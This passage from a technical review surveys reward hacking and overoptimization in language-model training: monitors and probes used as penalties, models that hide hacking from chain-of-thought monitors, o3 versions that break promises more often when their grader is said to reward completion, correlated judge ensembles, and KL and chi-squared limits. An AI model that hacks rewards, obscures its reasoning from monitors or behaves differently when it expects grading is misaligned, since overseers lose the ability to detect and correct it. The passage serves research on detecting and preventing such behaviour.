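Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two environments. They used stricter thresholds and easier problems, replaced the probe penalty with filtering, and chose a more capable judge. The table compares hacking rates with those of unmonitored training.

| Environment and monitor | Simple design | Redesigned (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | No reduction | −22.4 |
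| Medical chat, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | −9 |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | −86.2 |

In medical chat, both redesigned monitors reduced hacking to the level seen in training without the loophole, and performance fell by at most 1.2 points. The probe needed a very strict threshold to do this, which raised its detection rate from 18% to 75% but also raised its false-alarm rate from 10% to 48%, so it would have discarded nearly half of the acceptable answers. Filtering can still work at that rate if enough good answers remain to learn from.

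The biography judge almost eliminated hacking, which the paper defines as an accuracy score below 0.20 with a detail score above 0.70. Accuracy, the share of stated facts that a checker could confirm, was 0.11 after unmonitored training and 0.32 with the redesigned judge. The 0.32 is higher than the original model's 0.23 but well below the 0.49 reached by training without the loophole.

The biography probe did much worse because it detected only about 30% of the hacks that arose in training, compared with 68% of invented facts in its own dataset. Easier problems and filtering even made its results slightly worse, and no change in how a penalty is applied can make up for a monitor that misses most of the behaviour.

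All of these results come from one small model and from loopholes that the researchers knew about and could label exactly. Larger models might evade monitors in more sophisticated ways, and in ordinary training nobody has correct labels to check the monitor against.

### When a model follows its grader

A model trained with a penalty can also change its behaviour only when it expects to be graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested how strongly a model's behaviour depends on what its grader is said to reward. The tests used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

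The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents such as articles and memos. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's documents stated the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it.

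| Version of o3 | Promises broken: grader said to reward completion | Promises broken: grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. It also grew in a second test, on falsifying reports. For harmless choices of coding style, the average difference over 14 evaluations grew too, although the increase was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others. When the documents set users against leadership, with no mention of the grader, the results changed comparatively little during training. The researchers checked several other explanations, including that later versions absorb the documents better, and found that none adequately accounted for the increase.

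Models trained to cheat on tests were also more responsive to their grader's supposed preference. Among copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift toward that preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after this training. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose from 2 to 15 points.

Højmark and colleagues argue that this tendency could weaken alignment training. Penalizing a behaviour might teach a model only that graders punish it in certain settings, and the behaviour could return where no grader seems to be present. A monitor could be accurate on every output it sees during training and still give no protection elsewhere. They cite earlier work in which training against scheming generalized worse when the model was more aware of its graders. Their own experiment demonstrates the sensitivity to graders, but it didn't include a monitor penalty, so it doesn't show that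 such a penalty would have this effect.

### Should developers train against monitors at all?

Some people object to the practice on principle. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on the tools they use to inspect how the model produced it. He reasons that training on those tools teaches the model to defeat them, so developers can no longer use them to detect misbehaviour.

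The best-known evidence for this view concerns chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that a monitor that reads this reasoning can detect reward hacking far better than one that sees only actions and outputs, even when the monitor is weaker than the model it monitors. But when they made the monitor part of the reward, the model learned to hack without revealing it in its reasoning. Korbak, Carroll and Baker describe OpenAI's commitment not to apply such training pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. A brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, recommends a similar norm.

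*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) tentatively supports training on some proxies, provided they are strong and varied enough and developers keep others for evaluation. It points out that developers already train on imperfect proxies, since standard methods reward outputs that look good to a human or AI judge, and that the resulting models are helpful and honest in most situations. It also accepts that training on any proxy partly selects for misbehaviour that is harder to detect. The good record of current models is weaker evidence than it seems, because people assess it largely by how outputs look, which is also what the training rewarded.

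Goodfire, which develops tools for interpreting models, argues that many attempts to use such tools in training fail because they work against what the rest of the training teaches. It proposes shaping what a model learns from each example instead. Wong and colleagues found that making the honest task easier reduced hacking without any monitor, which is consistent with part of this argument.

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) offers a narrower defence. Byrnes agrees that the straightforward approach is almost certainly a bad idea for language models, and instead proposes a system with separate parts for beliefs and desires. The monitor reads the beliefs but its reward changes only the desires, so training cannot directly alter the representations that the monitor reads. Byrnes later added that the system could still learn to repeat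 a deception that happened to escape the monitor, which is the same problem as an obfuscated policy.

Both sides value a monitor that the model hasn't been trained against, but keeping one is difficult. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that it had mistakenly graded the reasoning of several released models, despite its policy against doing so. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by Redwood Research, describes similar errors that affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

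OpenAI found no clear loss in monitors' ability to detect misbehaviour from the reasoning, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's investigation describes one such effect. The faulty grading affected 1.5% of responses in GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. If a few of those revealed a misaligned goal and lost reward for it, the model could have learned to leave that goal out of its reasoning while its average score on monitoring tests stayed the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

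Even a monitor that developers keep out of training can lose accuracy. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that penalizing only final outputs can make the reasoning less informative. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may also start to write safe-looking reasoning. If such reasoning tends to precede safe-looking answers, training reinforces the reasoning along with the answers.

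Wong and colleagues found a similar effect among judges in three coding runs. The judge used in training became 43% less accurate, and three judges not used in training became 30% to 34% less accurate. These three evidently shared many of the first judge's weaknesses, so a second language model is a poor check on the first unless developers also compare its judgments with human labels on the outputs that training produced.

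## Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

A developer who doesn't trust a single reward model or judge can score each output with several, called an ensemble, and hope that they make different mistakes. The developer then needs a rule for combining their scores into one. A cautious rule gives an output a low combined score when there is reason to doubt the high individual scores.

### Three ways to combine scores

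Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three rules:

- The mean rule averages the scores.
- The worst-case rule takes the lowest score.
- The uncertainty-weighted rule takes the mean and subtracts λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose four of five reward models score answer A 5 and the fifth scores it 0, while all five score answer B 3. The mean rule prefers A, 4 to 3. The worst-case rule gives A 0, and the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 0.5 gives A 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2. Both cautious rules therefore prefer B, which still scores 3.

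The mean works well if the members' errors cancel, but large overestimates from a few members can make it too high. The worst-case rule never overrates an output that at least one member scores correctly or too low, but it can reject a good answer because one member scores it too low. The uncertainty-weighted rule relies on the members disagreeing most where their mean is least accurate.

The members' scores also have to be comparable. Since training on comparisons doesn't fix a zero point, one reward model may score every answer to a prompt 3 points higher than another does. The same member would then usually give the lowest score, whatever the answer. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* with a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

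### One formula for all three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from a single formula. They treat the score r as uncertain and imagine an adversary who can make low scores more probable. The adversary tries to minimize the average score, but pays β times the KL divergence between the altered distribution and the original one. The adversary's best choice is to multiply the probability of each score by e^(−r/β) and rescale. The average score plus the payment then equals:

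−β · ln(average of e^(−r/β))

A large β heavily penalizes changes to the weights, so the result approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the worst-case rule. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the mean minus variance/(2β), which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β).

For answer A, the results are:

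| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| 10 | 3.78 | 3.80 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −16.00 |

The approximation is good at large β. At β = 0.1 it gives A a score of −16, although no model scored A below 0.

Hahami and colleagues suggest setting λ equal to β, the coefficient that limits the policy's drift from its reference, so that developers don't have to tune λ separately. They acknowledge that the two coefficients do different jobs and that setting them equal is a simplification, so the derivation doesn't show that this is the right amount of caution. The variance is also hard to estimate. With five ensemble members, the typical error in the estimate is 71% if the scores are normally distributed, and reducing it to 10% would take about 200 members.

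The exact formula never falls below the lowest score. If all five models score a harmful answer 5, the result is 5 for every β. The uncertainty-weighted rule also gives 5, because the variance is zero.

### The experiments of 2023

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with seven billion parameters, in place of human raters, as their measure of true quality. They had it label pairs of answers, then trained on those labels five much smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

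The first experiment selected the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 candidate answers. Ensembles improved final quality over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean rule eventually picked worse answers as the number of candidates grew, but the two cautious rules did not.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules alone reduced this decline but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without a notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing the decline required a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance significantly.

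With noisy labels, the variance across the reward models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when training maximized the mean score, but only about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule. This suggests that maximizing the mean let the policy exploit answers that only some of the models overrated.

The set-up favoured ensembles because randomly reversed labels don't lead every member to learn the same wrong preference. Human raters, however, may share a bias, such as a liking for long answers, and every member can learn it.

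Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They compared ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members they pretrained separately with different seeds. When they used reward models to select summaries, a larger reward model rated the selected summary higher than the original policy's in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared a pretrained model, and 90% with a separately pretrained ensemble. The rule for combining the members' scores mattered little, though the mean was usually among the best and the worst-case rule was generally inferior.

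Even separately pretrained ensemble members shared some errors, and reinforcement learning exploited them. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of the answers contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. In another task, summaries doubled in length. When the policy was rewarded for agreeing with the source text, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which left fewer facts to get wrong.

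Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble's uncertainty estimates tend to flag borderline cases but are too low for outputs far from the training data. A policy can therefore move to outputs that all members score wrongly in the same way. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for averaged rewards. If the members are unbiased, the policy's expected true reward approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of members. If they share a bias, adding members moves the policy toward the one that is optimal for the biased reward.

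### How correlation limits an average

Suppose J judges each make an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of their averaged error follows in three steps:

- The averaged error is the sum of the J errors divided by J, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by J².
- The variance of the sum includes σ² for each judge and ρσ² for each of the J(J − 1) ordered pairs of judges.
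- Dividing by J² gives σ²·[1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

With five judges, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.6, the variance of their mean is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. The mean of J independent judges would have a variance of 1/J, so the panel is equivalent to 1/0.68, or about 1.5, independent judges. In general, this effective number is J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ).

Averaging a hundred such judges would give a variance of 0.604, and no number of them could reduce it below 0.6. A safety margin depends on the standard deviation, which five such judges reduce from 1 to only 0.82, whereas five independent judges would reduce it to 0.45.

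### How many independent judges a panel contains

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven model families judge whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

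The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was correct on 72.0% of 1,000 items, close to the best single judge's 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent, and their unanimous verdicts were correct only 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated weighting of the judges' votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual accuracy and the accuracy expected under independence.

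Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But in the main analysis, shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap.

More accurate judges can make more correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels of judges on pairs of answers with trusted labels. Ten judges built from small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were correct 91% to 93% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56, and the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. On a safety dataset, their error correlation was 0.60.

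Adding five open judges to six frontier models raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority vote was correct 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies. A less correlated panel can therefore be less accurate if its members are weaker.

Using the same model with different prompts or training seeds adds little to an ensemble. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels and found that the 21 together were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

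All of these figures describe fixed sets of examples. Reinforcement learning can change the correlation, because it moves the policy to different outputs.

### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part shared by all judges and a private part. Averaging over J judges divides the private variance by J but leaves the shared variance unchanged. The variance among the judges' scores, which measures their disagreement, depends only on the private part and averages (J − 1)/J times the private variance.

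For five judges whose errors each have a total variance of 1, this gives:

| Shared variance | Private variance | Average disagreement | Variance of the averaged error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

In this example, the judges disagree least when their average is least reliable. A developer who trusted only outputs with low disagreement could discard outputs whose errors averaging would have removed and keep those on which the judges make the same error.

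Afrin and Shihab also prove that no calculation using only the judges' scores can identify a shared error. Suppose five judges all give an answer a 5. Its true quality may be 5, or it may be 1 with every judge overrating it by 4. The scores are the same in both cases, so any rule based on them gives the same result. Telling the cases apart requires outside evidence or an assumption about how the errors arise.

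### How much the selected output can be overrated

The error that remains after averaging is the one that an optimizer can exploit. Let v be the variance of the averaged error, and suppose that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. If an optimizer picks the highest mean score among K candidates, Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected overstatement is at most:

b + √(2v ln K)

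Here b is the amount by which the panel overrates all answers to the prompt. The other term is the bound derived earlier on the largest of K errors, with the panel's variance in place of a single judge's.

With 100 candidates and b = 0, the bound is 3.03 for one judge with a variance of 1. Five judges with a correlation of 0.6 lower it to 2.50, and an unlimited number would lower it only to 2.35. Five independent judges would lower it to 1.36.

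The optimizer can pick an inferior answer only if that answer's error exceeds the best candidate's by at least the difference in quality. The expected loss of quality is therefore at most 2√(2v ln K), or 5.0 for the five correlated judges. The offset b doesn't affect this loss because it raises every candidate's score equally.

The bound assumes that, apart from the offset, the errors average zero over the distribution the candidates are drawn from. It also holds for a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors keep the same properties whatever those scores were. Training may violate this condition by moving the policy toward answers that the whole panel scores too high.

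### Measuring shared errors from outside

To estimate v, a developer needs a measure of true quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. Researchers often use a stronger judge, but its errors then look like errors shared by the whole panel. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, an anchor with an error variance of 1 raised the estimate to 1.626.

Two anchors can correct this if their errors are independent of each other and of the panel's. The developer subtracts each anchor's score from the panel's and calculates the covariance of the two differences. The panel's error appears in both differences, but each anchor's error appears in only one, so it averages out. In the simulation, this gave 0.623.

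But independent anchors are hard to find. If an anchor shares the panel's errors, subtraction cancels the shared errors and makes the panel's errors look smaller than they are. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as anchors. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model must have been a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts.

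Afrin and Shihab found a modest benefit from ensembles in tests on real reward models. They generated 32 answers per prompt with each of two small language models and used a separate reward model as the anchor. A panel of four reward models was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Compared with one reward model, the panel reduced the selected answer's overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The loss of quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. They tested only one panel of four, so the improvement may partly reflect which models they added.

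A second test used every combination of five reward models on mathematics problems with known answers. The full panel chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average. No rule for combining their scores was clearly better than the mean, but the test could hardly have detected a difference. The candidates included a correct answer for 44 of the 120 problems. The mean rule picked a correct answer for 12 of those, and the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules each picked one for 13.

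Afrin and Shihab also tried to certify a limit on the selected answer's error. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for estimation error was about 0.61, while the estimated variance was typically 0.017. In all 855 settings, the resulting limit was no tighter than the one already implied by the range of possible scores. They estimate that a useful certificate would need about 100,000 pairs.

### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

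A developer can also measure uncertainty without a second reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) lower the score of answers unlike those the language model usually gives. Offline reinforcement learning similarly penalizes uncertain predictions, but here the uncertainty is about the score of a finished answer.

Their method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The prediction error α should be small for familiar answers and large for unusual ones. Best-of-N selection picks the answer with the highest reward score after subtracting λα. The researchers call this "caution" because it penalizes the kind of prediction error that exploration methods often reward as novelty.

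The predictor was trained on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested on new GSM8K problems and two harder collections. Each cell gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of candidates, then the accuracy with 512.

| Problems | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
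| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the harder datasets, ignoring the reward model worked best. Part of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number in a set format, and in one of the paper's examples the reward model scored a long, wrong answer that didn't follow this instruction higher than a short, correct one that did, while the penalty favoured the correct one.

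A more accurate predictor doesn't always select better answers. A larger network predicted the representations with about half the error of a small one, but selected correct answers from 512 candidates slightly less often (80.2% against 82.2%). Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger network also predicted unfamiliar answers well, which made them harder to detect.

The theory treats each answer as a random vector from a normal distribution. The true reward depends only on certain familiar directions, where the reward model is exactly right. The other directions don't affect the true reward, but they may strongly affect the reward model's score. Ordinary best-of-N selection then achieves a fixed fraction of the best available reward. That fraction is 1/√2, or about 71%, if the score varies as much with the irrelevant directions as with the familiar ones.

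A strong enough penalty on the unfamiliar directions keeps the expected loss below a limit that doesn't depend on N. The best available reward keeps growing with N, so the loss becomes a negligible share of it. The model explains how a penalty can help, but it doesn't reproduce the decline in the experiments, because even ordinary selection keeps improving in the model as N grows.

A penalty on unfamiliarity can catch an error that a whole ensemble shares, but only if the error occurs on unusual answers. The theory also assumes that unfamiliar features never make an answer better, but the best answer to a hard problem may be unusual.

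## Limiting how far the policy moves from a reference

A reward model may badly overrate some strange text, but this does no harm if the policy never produces it. Developers can therefore keep the policy close to a reference whose ordinary outputs the proxy scores fairly well, instead of correcting the proxy.

Limiting the distance from the reference helps only if the proxy's worst errors are on outputs that the reference rarely gives. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible outputs, where the reference has an average true reward of 0.31. If the proxy overrates two rare, bad outputs, optimization first raises the true reward to 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40 as the pressure increases, so a limit on distance could stop it near the peak. If the proxy overrates an output that is already common, the true reward falls from the start.

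### True reward against distance

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true reward changes as a policy moves away from its reference. As in Coste and colleagues' later experiments, a large "gold" reward model replaced human raters. It had six billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which Gao and colleagues used to train smaller proxy models. As they optimized policies against the proxies, the gold score rose and then fell.

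With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference, these formulas fitted the gold score:

- For best-of-n selection, it is d(α − βd).
- For reinforcement learning, it is d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The second returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, or about 6 nats (the unit of KL divergence when logarithms are natural). That formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats.

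Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

At a given distance from the reference, the gold score was about the same with or without a KL penalty. The penalty only made the policy stop earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Stopping earlier can still matter a great deal, as in the lie-detector experiments, where a strong KL penalty kept models honest despite a weak detector.

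The curves don't give developers a universal safe distance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection to reach the same gold score, so a limit that suits one method may not suit the other. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds that earlier researchers often took the proxy as given without asking how much divergence its preference data can support. Without a gold model, a developer has to find the peak by checking outputs, or set the limit by calibration.

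A small KL divergence can also be misleading. When the legal-reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* went from 15 to 45 training steps, its logged KL divergence rose only from 0.0009 to 0.007, but its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. If the logged value is a per-token average, 0.007 amounts to about 3.6 nats over a 500-token answer.

Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and two related methods on summarizing Reddit posts. The tests used three model sizes and seven settings of the coefficient that controls drift, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. Quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. When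 the limit on drift was loose, quality peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

The smallest model, with one billion parameters, got worse almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, showed little or no decline under one of the three methods. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the training objective, which leaves much of the policy undetermined. It compares the two answers in each recorded pair, so it does little to determine how likely the policy is to give answers that aren't in the data.

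### Rare outputs with huge errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask when a KL limit can control a proxy's errors. They write the proxy reward as V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. Whether the limit can control the error depends on how quickly large errors become rare under the reference policy. The error has a heavy tail if the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. A normal distribution, by contrast, has a light tail.

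Suppose the chance of an error above t under the reference policy is 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one output in a billion and average 1,500. A new policy produces such outputs 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference. Its average proxy reward is higher by about 0.01 × 1,500 = 15. Its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.15, because the divergence uses the logarithm of the increase in probability and weights it by the 1% of outputs affected.

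The policy can do even better with rarer outputs. The proxy reward rises by about 15 in each row of the table. The last column gives the largest increase possible at the same KL divergence if the errors were normal with a standard deviation of one.

| Errors used | Share under the reference | Share under the new policy | KL divergence | Largest increase with normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
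| Above 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 0.07 |
| Above 10 million | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 0.008 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that this works for any heavy-tailed proxy reward. Some policy has an average proxy reward as high as we like and a KL divergence from the reference as small as we like. If true utility has a light tail, that policy is hardly more useful than the reference, since almost all of its outputs are the same as the reference's.

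If the errors have light tails, a small KL divergence allows only a small average error. For normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average error at a KL divergence of D is at most σ√(2D). This is the earlier bound on the largest of K errors, with D in place of ln K. So the proxy reward minus σ√(2D) is a valid lower bound on a policy's average true reward, no matter how training found the policy. At 2 nats, the margin is 2σ. As before, a test set can't confirm σ or the shape of the tail for very rare outputs.

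Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true utility V and proxy error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the best policy's true utility grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. For example, if V and X are normal with equal variances, half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in true utility, so more optimization always helps.

Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell, so at least one of these conditions must have failed. Kwa and colleagues suspect independence. In one of their examples, V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy makes errors, with a standard deviation of 2, only when V is between −1 and 1. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality. However, very high scores come almost entirely from large errors on these mediocre outputs, so the average true utility of high-scoring outputs approaches 1 instead of growing without limit.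 (The paper gives the limit as 0, but selection still favours the best of the mediocre outputs.)

### Which tail do real reward models have?

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models. They also used the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but the chat model's texts are closer to what a policy would write.

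To look for rarer errors, the researchers also searched directly for high-scoring sequences. The best one scored 2.24, compared with the chat model's average of −0.33, but its probability under the chat model was around e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and an average score only 0.026 higher, so the sequence was a very poor way to exploit the proxy.

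This is good evidence that these two models weren't vulnerable to the rare-output strategy, although a better search might have found worse errors. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) found that a policy trained to exploit a reward model can itself produce a heavy-tailed distribution of rewards. The gold reward rose sharply and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off with a Rényi penalty, which punishes large increases in probability more severely.

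Developers can remove the heavy tail by limiting the proxy's scores to a fixed range. This is reasonable when extreme scores are mistakes, but less so when they are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system, which would then get no extra reward for very large gains and no extra penalty for very large losses.

### Chi-squared penalties

Chi-squared divergence is another way to penalize large increases in probability. It is the average of π/π_ref − 1 over the new policy's outputs. An output that has become 1,000 times as likely counts as 999 in this average, but only as ln 1,000, or about 6.9, in the average that defines KL divergence. In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 in the first row, 10 million in the second and a billion in the third, so it grows while the KL divergence shrinks.

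Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use it to derive a lower bound on true reward. Their bound needs the correlation r between the proxy and true rewards under the reference policy. The argument has three steps:

- Measure both rewards as standard deviations above their averages under the reference. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder Z, which has mean zero and variance one and is uncorrelated with the true reward.
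- Under a new policy, the average of Z can't exceed the square root of the chi-squared divergence, √χ². This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
- The improvement in true reward is therefore at least (proxy improvement − √(1 − r²)·√χ²)/r.

Suppose r is 0.8, so √(1 − r²) is 0.6. If the proxy improves by 0.9 standard deviations at a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward improves by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375. If the proxy improves by 1 standard deviation at a divergence of 4, the bound is −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the reference, but by at most 0.25.

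A developer can estimate r by measuring the true reward on samples from the reference, which is much easier than finding a proxy's rarest errors. But those rare errors can still affect r and the variances. If the proxy's variance is infinite, as it can be when its distribution has very heavy tails, the bound is useless.

Outside chatbots, the penalty's effect also depends on which distributions it compares. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference each time, so its actions stayed close to the reference's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there, which they estimate with a second network.

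The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. For the chatbot, where each answer is a single action, both penalties compare distributions of answers.

| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
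| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

All of these penalties worked far better than none. For the chatbot, the difference between them was smaller than the variation between KL runs. The gains in the other tasks come mainly from comparing states, since a chi-squared penalty on actions alone did about as well as the KL penalty. Choosing the best penalty strength also required the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have during training.

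*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) adds a chi-squared penalty to a method that, like DPO, learns directly from preference pairs. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training toward policies where small changes to the model's parameters have little effect on the reward, because reward models tend to be more accurate for such policies. It reports better results than a KL penalty on several language tasks.

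### Stopping before the true reward can fall

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a rule for when to stop optimizing. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, and a reward function is the direction in that space in which the reward increases fastest.

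If the angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, moving straight in the proxy's direction raises both rewards. Eventually the policy reaches a side of the shape and has to change direction to move along it. The proxy reward still rises, but the true reward may now fall.

Suppose the proxy points north and the true reward points 30 degrees west of north. If a side turns the policy 40 degrees east of north, its path is 70 degrees from the true reward's direction, so the true reward keeps rising. If the side turns it 70 degrees east of north, the angle is 100 degrees, so the true reward falls.

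The developer knows only that the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. Training should therefore stop once the policy's path is more than 90° − θ from the proxy's direction, which is when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its maximum rate. For θ = 30°, training stops when the proxy improves at less than half its maximum rate.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments such as grids and random networks of states. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases without the rule, and in none with it. However, policies trained with the rule lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops optimization as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even if the actual one would keep rising.

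The rule requires the developer to set an upper limit on θ in advance. If the limit is too high, optimization merely stops too soon, but if it is too low, the true reward may fall as far as it would without the rule. The developer can estimate θ from expensive evaluations of true reward, but must also estimate how often the policy visits each state, which is hard in large environments.

### Quantilizers

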